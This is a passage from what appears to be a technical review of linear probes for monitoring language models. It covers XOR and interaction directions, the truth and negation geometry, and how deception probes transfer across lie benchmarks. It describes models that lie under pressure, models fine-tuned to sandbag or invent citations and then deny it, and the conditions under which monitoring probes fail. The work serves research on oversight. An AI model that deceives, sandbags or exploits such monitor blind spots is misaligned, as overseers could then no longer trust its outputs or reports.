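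Probes also need little training data. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts and then applied them unchanged to newer models derived from the original ones. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. An operator may therefore be able to keep using a probe when the model changes, at least within the four model families in the study.

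Linear probes are often nearly as accurate as more complex methods. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's linear probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller language-model classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so the Haiku classifier worked better combined with the probe than with the smaller classifier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes during training, penalizing a model when they detected harmfulness. Linear probes and nonlinear ones with up to 16 boundaries gave similar trade-offs between reducing harm and keeping the model useful.

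The format problem is also a weak argument for a more complex readout, because a nonlinear probe trained on the same scam messages could learn the same style. A second stage helps most with this problem if it was not trained on the same examples. The language model in Kramár and colleagues' system follows written instructions and was not trained on the probe's dataset. Anthropic's probe and Haiku classifier were trained on largely the same exchanges, so a cue that misleads one could mislead the other, although their errors were partly independent in testing.

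## Which geometry language models have

The approaches above rely on different assumptions about how a model represents harmful intent and deception in its activations. Shared directions and separate detectors work best if each condition keeps the same direction whether or not the other is present, while a single probe for the combination benefits from a strong interaction direction. Experiments on language models since 2024 have found that consistent directions and interactions coexist, but the size of the interaction varies widely between pairs of conditions.

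### The XOR experiments

An interaction direction lets a linear probe read XOR, so researchers can look for interactions by training linear probes on XOR. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an online discussion that a model that linearly represents two features may also linearly represent their XOR, even if the XOR has no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) reports trying to prove Shah wrong and finding that Shah was right.

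The main experiment used about 1,500 true and false statements about the locations of cities, plus their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text therefore had three features: the speaker, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the layer 14 activation of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on the final full stop, then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the remaining 20%.

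The probes detected the XOR of speaker and negation with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and did equally well on every other XOR that Marks tried. Speaker and negation are the more telling pair, because no model should need the condition "either Alice is speaking or the sentence contains 'not', but not both". Marks also divided the statements into those with and without "not", and subtracted each group's average activation from the statements in that group. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR of "not" and the speaker, so the XOR had a direction of its own.

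The effect may be weaker with other data and models. Another researcher put the same two names in front of Amazon reviews and used a different model. In preliminary results, probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. A flat code allows 75% accuracy, since a weighted sum can get three of the four cases right.

### Why XOR is readable

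Marks concluded that chance was not the explanation, although an activation with 5,120 numbers might happen to contain a direction for almost anything. Marks tested this by using probes on a version of the model with the numbers shuffled within each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of its basic statistics.

Marks thought it more likely that XOR is a by-product of other computations. A model has good reason to compute some conjunctions, such as "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan", and to give them their own directions. If *a* and *b* are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

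*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*)

so a linear probe that can read *a*, *b* and their AND can also read XOR. "Alice" and "not" form no such natural pair, but many other features might each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe could add them up. Marks favoured this account but found it surprising that such scraps would add up to near-perfect accuracy.

Interference could produce the same result more directly. Each attention head brings in information from earlier tokens and has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. If a head helps to bring in both features, it contributes less to one when the other is also present. The first feature's direction then changes slightly depending on the second, and that change is an interaction direction. In a related example, Newgas's small network made XOR readable although it was trained only to compute AND.

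Alternatively, the XORs might be useful. A model's early layers have no information about which combinations the later layers will use, so training might favour computing many of them in advance. This resembles the neuroscientists' argument for random mixing.

However, no model can do this for every combination. With *n* features there are about 2ⁿ XORs of two or more of them, and a theorem by Forster implies that an activation needs at least about 2^(*n*/2) numbers to make them all linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 numbers, which is enough for at most 24 features. If XORs are by-products, they should be fairly strong for two features and fade away as more features are combined.

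### When a change in one feature breaks a probe for another

Marks was concerned that this could make ordinary probes fail outside their training data. Suppose a probe learns to detect truth from Alice's statements alone. In this training set, "true" and "true XOR Bob is speaking" have the same labels, so the probe puts weight on both directions. If the two directions are equally strong, the probe falls to chance when Bob speaks, as the harm probe did in the worked example when the interaction strength *c* was 1.

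Probes often transfer at least partly to new data, although the argument, taken literally, means that developers have to vary every feature a model represents, including ones they have never thought of. In Marks's own test, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones.

The usual reply is that basic features vary more than their XORs. In Marks's data, negation appeared along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward. A weak interaction raises a probe's error only slightly. In the worked example, the harm probe trained without deceptive cases misclassifies 3.0% of deceptive cases at *c* = 0.2, compared with 2.3% at *c* = 0.

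This protection depends on how the probe is trained. If the XOR direction has very little noise, a probe can read XOR almost perfectly from a small difference, as in Marks's tests. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights could then rely heavily on that direction. A penalty discourages this, and the difference-of-means method also gives small differences little weight.

### Truth and negation

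The pair that transferred less well in Marks's test has received closer study. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, investigated why truth probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They collected statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary, and added "not" to each to make a second set. They then fitted this formula to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B:

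activation ≈ *μ* + *τ***t**_G + *τp***t**_P

Here *μ* is the average activation for the statement's topic and polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated), *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

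The last term contains the product *τp*, so **t**_P is an interaction direction, like **w** in the worked example. *μ* absorbs the separate effect of polarity, so the formula has no term for it.

In this case the interaction direction tracks whether the city and country match, which is plainly useful to a model. The product is +1 when they match, both for a true affirmative statement, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and for a false negated one, such as "The city of Bhopal is not in India". Whether a direction counts as an interaction depends on which variables the researcher starts from, since one could equally treat matching and negation as the basic variables and truth as their XOR.

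Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on topics left out of training. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but wrong on almost every negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, so it fails on negated statements. In the worked example, a failure this severe requires *c* to be fairly close to 1. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, in LLaMA2-13B and in Gemma-7B.

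Some statements don't show the interaction. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" differ along the general direction but not along the polarity-sensitive one.

They also built a lie detector from the general direction, with adjustments for polarity and length. On new topics, its accuracy was 93.9%, similar to the 94.5% for logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements. On 104 clear-cut replies from role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The length adjustment may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that isolating the general direction helps a probe in unfamiliar settings.

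Even a single condition may need more than one axis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in 16 language models, probes for "is true" and "is false" do not point in exactly opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a line. It also reports that the directions are less opposed for the type of probe that generalizes better.

### Abstraction tests on Llama and Qwen

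In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied two of the neuroscientists' measures, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score, to language models. Their text task is much like the monkeys' hidden-rule task. Each line gives a nonsense word such as "baf", a response (left or right) and a reward ($25 or $5). The task uses four words at a time. Every 15 to 32 trials, the context switches without warning and the correct response reverses for all four words.

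The model reads the whole history and predicts the next response. After one error, a model that tracks the context can reverse its answers for the other three words before seeing them under the new rule, while a model that has only learned each word's response has to relearn the responses one by one. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model scored significantly above chance on the first of these other words. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 16.2% of the sessions they could classify showed inference.

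Context, response and reward together give eight conditions. The table shows the results for context, using activations from all the intermediate layers just before and just after the new word appears. Its last column is a rough calculation from the parallelism score, not a figure that Zeng and Wang report.

| | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | Parallelism score | Interaction variance relative to context |
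|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word, no inference | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.598 | 0.43 |
| Before the word, inference | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.29 |
| After the word, no inference | 0.728 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.66 |
| After the word, inference | 0.861 | 0.666 | 0.549 | 0.51 |

The calculation extends the worked example to eight conditions and assumes that the interactions are at right angles to the context direction and to one another. With a parallelism score of *P*, the interactions involving context together have (1 − *P*)/(*P* + ⅓) times as much variance as the context direction. The values in the table correspond to a combined *c* between 0.5 and 0.8. Noise in the average activations lowers the parallelism score and so makes the interactions look larger, while choosing the best of 24 ways to pair the conditions has the opposite effect.

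By this estimate, context has both a usable common direction and substantial interactions. CCGP is higher in sessions where the model infers the new rule than in sessions where it doesn't, but it drops sharply in both once the word appears. Bernardi and colleagues saw a similar drop in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and suspected that the brain was mixing context with the image to choose a response. Zeng and Wang tested this idea in the language models by removing the directions for word, response and reward. CCGP for context partly recovered, but not when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

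The effect of inference was strongest in the last third of the layers. In those layers, decoding accuracy for context after the word appeared was 0.881 in sessions with inference and 0.701 in sessions without it, and CCGP was 0.155 higher with inference. In the middle third, decoding accuracy was nearly the same (0.711 and 0.708). A developer who picks a middle layer by default could therefore miss the layers where a condition is most abstract.

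The identity of the word was much more abstract than the context. In both kinds of session, a decoder trained to tell two words apart in one context was 99% accurate in the other, and the parallelism score was above 0.95. This is consistent with the weaker results for context because the same interaction between word and context affects both decoders, and it can be small relative to the word's effect but large relative to the context's smaller effect. If deception has a smaller effect on the activations than harmful intent, an interaction between them will impair the deception probe more.

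Part of the contrast between sessions may come from differences between models. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83), so the sessions with inference came disproportionately from them. Comparing sessions within each model would remove these differences. Some evidence doesn't depend on them. Within the sessions that showed inference, context was less abstract on the trials the model got wrong.

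### Changing the geometry by training

Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the same task that used different nonsense words, to test whether geometry and inference change together. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638, although nothing in the training rewarded a particular geometry.

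They then tried the reverse, using a second training procedure that did not use the model's answers and optimized only for parallel directions. It averaged the activations for each of the eight conditions, found the direction between averages for each change of context, response or reward, and penalized the angles between directions for the same variable. Inference appeared in 43.2% of sessions, and accuracy on the first word that tests inference rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

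The gain in accuracy depended on which layers were trained with the penalty. It was 0.206 for the higher layers and 0.166 for the middle layers. The gain for the lower layers, 0.048, was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence so far that a consistent direction helps a language model rather than just accompanying success. But the penalty requires the true context of every trial, so the training may have helped simply by teaching the models to track context. A control that separates the contexts without making the arrows parallel could distinguish these explanations.

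Geometry also changes as a model works through a problem. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B solve nested logic problems made of AND, OR and XOR, writing out one step at a time. At each step they measured capacity, which is high when a few random dimensions of the activations are enough to separate "true" from "false". Capacity for a step's answer peaked just before the model wrote it, fell quickly, and rose again to a lower peak when a later step depended on that answer.

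An ordinary linear probe did not detect most of this, because its accuracy stayed high long after capacity had fallen. The activations had an effective dimensionality of only about 10 throughout. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model saves space by making only the currently relevant answers easy to separate. A measurement of geometry therefore applies to particular tokens as well as to a particular layer.

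### What random features can do

An accurate probe shows that activations contain information about a variable, but not how much of the activations' variation depends on it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use untrained features to show that a probe can be accurate even when little of the variation depends on the variable.

To build a random feature from two variables, such as the horizontal and vertical position of an object, we form a random weighted sum of them, add a random constant and take the cosine. Repeating this with new random numbers gives hundreds of cosines, each a wave across the plane of possible positions. With enough waves, a weighted sum of them can closely approximate any smooth function of position. A linear probe can therefore read the horizontal position from these features, as well as the product of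 the two variables, which represents XOR in the worked example.

Marks's test with a shuffled model suggests that random weights alone don't explain the XOR results in LLaMA-2-13B. But another researcher found that XOR could be read from small random networks, provided that several inputs carried copies of each feature.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that can be predicted from the variables. Because *r* variables can account for at most *r* dimensions, this share cannot exceed the share explained by the *r* largest principal components, and they report results relative to this ceiling. Spectral concentration measures how close those *r* components are to being linear functions of the variables. The third test is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another, much like CCGP.

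They checked the tests in a simulation with two variables. A linear probe could read both variables almost perfectly from networks with random weights once the networks had about 100 output features, but their reverse predictivity was only about 0.2 even with 1,024 features. A network trained to report the two variables reached 0.784, and one also trained with a penalty on large weights reached 0.994, although a linear probe read the variables perfectly from both. Reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so training with the penalty increases the variance along the variable's direction.

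The two largest principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the penalized network, where they corresponded to the two variables, and about 25% in the random network.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained vision models, which are not language models. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles and used the positions of people and animals as the variables. For DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta, linear probes explained 88% of the variation in position. Reverse predictivity was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same network with random weights. In one style, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

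For probes trained on one style and tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in models with random weights. The trained vision models thus had directions for position that were partly consistent across styles, although their activations mostly varied for other reasons. Probes read positions more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models' activations.

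On two standard sets of simpler images, though, the trained model had lower reverse predictivity than the random one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work. A low score for deception in a language model would not be surprising, because the model represents many other things. Reverse predictivity is also misleadingly low for concepts stored in superposition, so the transfer test is probably the most useful of the three for a safety monitor.

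### How large the interactions are

These results do not fit a purely flat code or a purely random one. The interaction between truth and speaker is small enough for a probe to transfer well. The combined *c* is roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for context and the other variables in Zeng and Wang's task, and *c* is probably close to 1 for truth and negation. The interaction is largest where the combination is evidently useful to the model, but three examples are too few to establish a rule.

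None of these studies measured the interaction between harmful intent and deception, so it could fall anywhere in this range. The combination may well be useful to a model, since fraud is a common topic in its training text, but this is a guess.

The measurement itself is simple. Researchers would collect examples of all four cases, average the activations for each case at one layer, and compute

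harm = (fraud + hospital − poker − tax) / 4

deception = (fraud − hospital + poker − tax) / 4

interaction = (fraud − hospital − poker + tax) / 4

where each name stands for the average activation in that case. Dividing the length of the interaction by the length of the harm vector gives *c* relative to harm, and dividing it by the length of the deception vector gives *c* relative to deception. Random errors in thousands of dimensions add up and make the interaction look longer than it is. To correct for this, researchers can compute each vector separately from two halves of the data and use the dot product of the two results as its squared length.

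The angle between the harm and deception directions would also be worth reporting. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models combine two concepts reliably when their directions are nearly perpendicular and tend to fail when the directions are close. The paper tested multi-step questions and factual recall in different languages, not safety conditions.

If researchers wrote all four cases in two formats, following Devbunova's design, they would have eight conditions and could calculate CCGP and the parallelism score for harm and deception as Zeng and Wang did for context. They would also need to repeat these measurements at several layers and several points in the reply.

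## How well deception probes transfer to other kinds of deception

A probe trained on one kind of deception often works on another, but it can also fail completely or rank the examples backwards. On one benchmark, the same probe had an AUROC of 1.00 in one scenario and 0.12 in another. In several such cases, the model's activations contain a direction that works for both kinds, but training on one kind produced a different direction.

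### The first test sets

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on Llama-3.3-70B with the honest and deceptive instruction pairs described earlier, then tested it on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. Jayabahu reports that its AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which was strong early evidence that a deception probe could transfer. But Natarajan and colleagues found that the same kind of probe did little better than chance on sandbagging in the smaller Gemma 2 9B.

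The original detection rate on roleplaying was reported as 96% instead of 73.2% because of an error in how the released code set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the code used the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

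The 1% false alarm rate in that result applies to ordinary chat replies, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes as transcripts unrelated to deception. A monitor must also avoid flagging honest replies in scenarios where lying is likely, and these can look more like lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) retrained the probe on the same model and set a separate threshold for each of five such scenarios, so that it flagged 1% of the honest replies in each. It caught 32% of the lies on average.

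### Liars' Bench

Those five scenarios come from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Four open models generated the replies. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark's own probe uses activations from layer 20, and Al Zami and colleagues trained a second one the same way at layer 40. The training data for both consisted of instruction pairs and included none of these scenarios.

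| Scenario | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | It gives a false answer because the prompt asks for one | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | It misleads others about an illegal trade | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.45 | 0.52 |
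| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40, with the same training data, makes it work on denied knowledge but fail on insider trading. Moustafa and colleagues saw a similar change with a Mistral model. Their probe's AUROC on harm-pressure choice fell from 0.64 at a layer a fifth of the way through the model to 0.31 at one two-thirds of the way through.

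At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary replies, the layer 40 probe caught none of the 139 lies about knowledge, despite its AUROC of 0.94.

Wording may explain much of that AUROC. In this scenario, the model denies knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that gives denials low scores will rank most lies below most honest replies, also because of wording.

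Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On 78 lies and 112 honest replies of this form, the layer 40 probe scored 0.779. Only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so the probe picks up something besides the wording. It could still be picking up differences between the questions, since the lies and the honest replies answer different ones.

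Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the hazardous multiple-choice questions behind the harm-pressure scenarios. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, and manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate. Wrong labels may be one reason even probes trained on harm-pressure choice itself reached only 0.75 to 0.82 in Moustafa and colleagues' tests.

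### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid or invalid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novel
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong.

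They added two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to get its original answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, they labelled the reply a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest replies.

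In the expectation-inverted set, a true or false statement follows an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted | About 0.55 |
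| Sycophantic | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five kinds | About 0.28 |

The good transfer among the five kinds is less impressive than it looks, because four of them differ mostly in topic. In each of the four, the model answers a user's factual question. Probes can transfer easily between topics. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history transferred perfectly between all three. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probes may have learned to detect the invitation, as Nyoma acknowledges.

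### Why inverted expectations reverse the ranking

In most training data for deception probes, an honest reply is true and does what the user asked, while a lie is false and does not. When a user asks for a fact, a false statement also fails to give them what they asked for.

In the expectation-inverted set, statements come after an instruction to be dishonest, so true statements, rather than false ones, break it. A probe trained on this set learns to give true statements high deception scores. It therefore tends to rank ordinary statements backwards, scoring the true ones as more deceptive even though they are honest.

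Such a probe's AUROC on ordinary statements would be close to 0 if it responded only to literal truth, and close to 1 if it responded only to whether the statement broke the user's instruction. The measured 0.28 is consistent with a probe that responds to both, but more strongly to literal truth. The same two extremes apply to probes trained on the five kinds and tested on the inverted set, where 0.55 is consistent with the two signals roughly cancelling. Ying and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

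### Training on every kind at once

A probe trained on all the sets did well on each, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and about as well as the best probe trained on a single set. Poor transfer between sets therefore does not mean that no single direction works for all of them.

This result also implies that the model's activations contain an interaction between the truth of a statement and the instruction before it, like the interaction between truth and negation in the previous section. The joint probe has to score false statements above true ones when the user wants facts, and the reverse when the user wants falsehoods. As with the customer records in the worked example, no linear probe could do this in a flat code.

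Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked on every set. After removing these shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate for one kind of truth and close to chance for the rest. When they erased the information about one kind of truth, probes trained on another kind still transferred to some sets but no longer to others. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

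A probe with 8,192 weights could work on every set by adding up several unrelated directions, each of which matters for only one kind of truth or deception, so its direction doesn't have to reflect a single concept. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing activations along most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more, while pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less.

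The joint probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success doesn't show whether probes transfer to new kinds. A better test leaves one kind out of training. Al Zami and colleagues did this with the first three and last two scenarios in the Liars' Bench table, plus the instruction pairs. Probes trained on one of these six sets had an average AUROC of 0.983 on new examples from that set and 0.732 on the other five. Probes trained on five sets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Without the knowledge report scenario, where wording matters so much, the averages on unseen sets rise to 0.758 for probes trained on one set and 0.915 for those trained on several.

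This gain suggests that the kinds of lie have something in common, because a sum of unrelated directions would not help with a kind absent from the probe's training data. Part of what they share may be a surface feature, such as a prompt that encourages the model to mislead.

Al Zami and colleagues also tried a direction that needs no examples of lies from the benchmark. They extended the persona axis from Mahadik and Skapars with characters who deny what they know and characters who are candid about it. This direction averaged 0.916 on the same six sets. Directions built from randomly chosen characters almost never exceeded 0.828, so the choice of characters mattered. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, the method averaged 0.453, compared with 0.559 for ordinary probes trained on one set. The low average came largely from the knowledge report scenario.

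### Predicting transfer from the geometry

The obvious way to compare two probes is to measure the angle between their directions. The cosine of this angle explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across Ying and colleagues' pairs of sets. Another measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98%:

similarity = (*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂) / √((*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂))

Here *w*₁ is the direction of the probe being transferred, *w*₂ is the direction of a probe trained on the kind of deception in the test set, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

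The ordinary cosine weights every direction equally, including the thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Differences between two probes along those directions barely affect their scores. For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.80, so the probes seem nearly opposed. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83, because the scores depend mostly on the first axis, where the probes agree.

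*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂ is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole fraction is the correlation between those scores. If the second probe is nearly perfect, its scores closely match the true labels, so a high correlation with them almost guarantees that the first probe has a high AUROC.

The 98% is therefore less surprising than it first appears, and Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point. In their own comparison, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 67% of the variation and the ordinary cosine 41%. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception to train the second probe. Researchers can use it to see why a probe failed, but an operator can't use it to predict how a probe will do on a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of.

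### How post-training moved sycophantic lying

Ying and colleagues used these tools to compare chat models with their base models, the versions that haven't yet been post-trained into assistants. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.74 and 0.59. In the chat models, the probe directions for sycophancy were also less similar to those for the other kinds.

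The Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights. Transfer to sycophantic lies was already weak in the base models, so post-training seems to have widened an existing gap. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though both could result from the same training.

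### Newer models and lies learned in training

In all the scenarios so far except gender secret, something in the prompt leads the model to lie. Developers also worry that a model could learn to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to make 13 models that hide something. For example, one kind invents citations, and another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The models deny this when asked, but their written reasoning shows that they know it.

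Probes trained on instruction pairs had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Part of the drop was due to the threshold, since AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A second type of probe reads the activation at the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

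The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the gender secret behaviour with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe was still near chance, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

On other recent tests, probes do better than chance but are far from reliable. Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, used ten sets of lies from prompted and fine-tuned models, most of them built on Qwen 3.5 27B or Gemma 3 27B. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe, trained on instruction pairs, on eight of the sets. Its average AUROC was 0.784, which would have placed it fifth among 30 entries. The leading entries used active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

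*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) looks at whether more access to a model helps deception probes transfer. The probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on three other Liars' Bench scenarios. More access generally improved results on those three scenarios, but it improved results on instructed deception even more, so the gap between them grew.

### Three explanations for failed transfer

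A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may represent the two kinds along unrelated directions. The two kinds may share a direction, but the probe may have learned a different one that separates the training examples equally well. Or the label may mean something different in the two datasets, in which case the probe may still be detecting what it learned to detect.

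For sycophantic lying, joint training finds a shared direction, so the evidence favours the view that one exists but ordinary training data do not single it out. There are usually many candidate directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe to recognise deceptive arguments and then removed its direction. They needed about 20 rounds before nothing useful remained in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. They did not test which of these directions transfer. When Yoo and Skapars selected components, they found that the choice matters a great deal.

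*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows most clearly that better training examples can solve this problem. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B has to write its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. The AUROC, which here measures how often a probe scores correct answers as more honest than wrong ones, was 0.170 for the instruction-pair probe and 0.105 for a probe trained on true and false statements. Both probes had learned to score answers that followed the rule as honest.

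The remedy was to add training questions whose instructions demand a wrong answer, while still labelling the correct answer honest. A linear probe trained on this mixture scored 1.000 on the brackets test. It also scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, such as one for a flat-earther. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.438 on that test.

But removing the known misleading cues may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 on the role-play answers.

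Results from Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals also suggest that transfer depends on the training data. Across 14 wordings of the system prompt, probes retrained on ally trials for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A probe trained on one wording and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The truth was therefore still readable along one direction under every wording, and the wide spread came from retraining.

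The best explanation for the result on the expectation-inverted set is that the label changed meaning. Ying and colleagues label a true statement as a lie if the user asked for falsehoods, whereas *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels a correct answer as honest even if the model was instructed to give a wrong one. A probe can't satisfy both definitions, so poor transfer between datasets labeled in these two ways wouldn't be evidence about the model. Developers have to decide whether they want to detect falsehoods, broken instructions or attempts to mislead, and label all their data accordingly.

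Both explanations may apply to lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of fine-tuned models from earlier studies and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model isn't lying if it has come to believe a false statement or repeats it automatically, so a probe is correct not to flag the statement.

Even where the belief does seem to be present, the model could still represent different kinds of lies along unrelated directions. On Mistral's version of gender secret, Moustafa and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 1.00 when trained on that set, but at most 0.61 when trained on other lies. A probe trained on this lie can therefore detect it easily, but that doesn't show whether the lie shares a direction with prompted lies. Researchers could check by training one probe on prompted lies together with several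 kinds of trained lies, then testing it on a kind of trained lie left out of the training data.

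## Whether probes can tell the combination from one part alone

Even a deception probe that transferred perfectly would be a poor monitor for harmful intent combined with deception, because it would also flag harmless deception, such as a bluff in a card game. The monitor should not flag deception without harmful intent or harmful intent without deception, and no published study seems to have tested a probe for this combination against both. The closest evidence comes from tests of one part at a time, which compare two examples that share a topic or wording but differ in harm or in deception.

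### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

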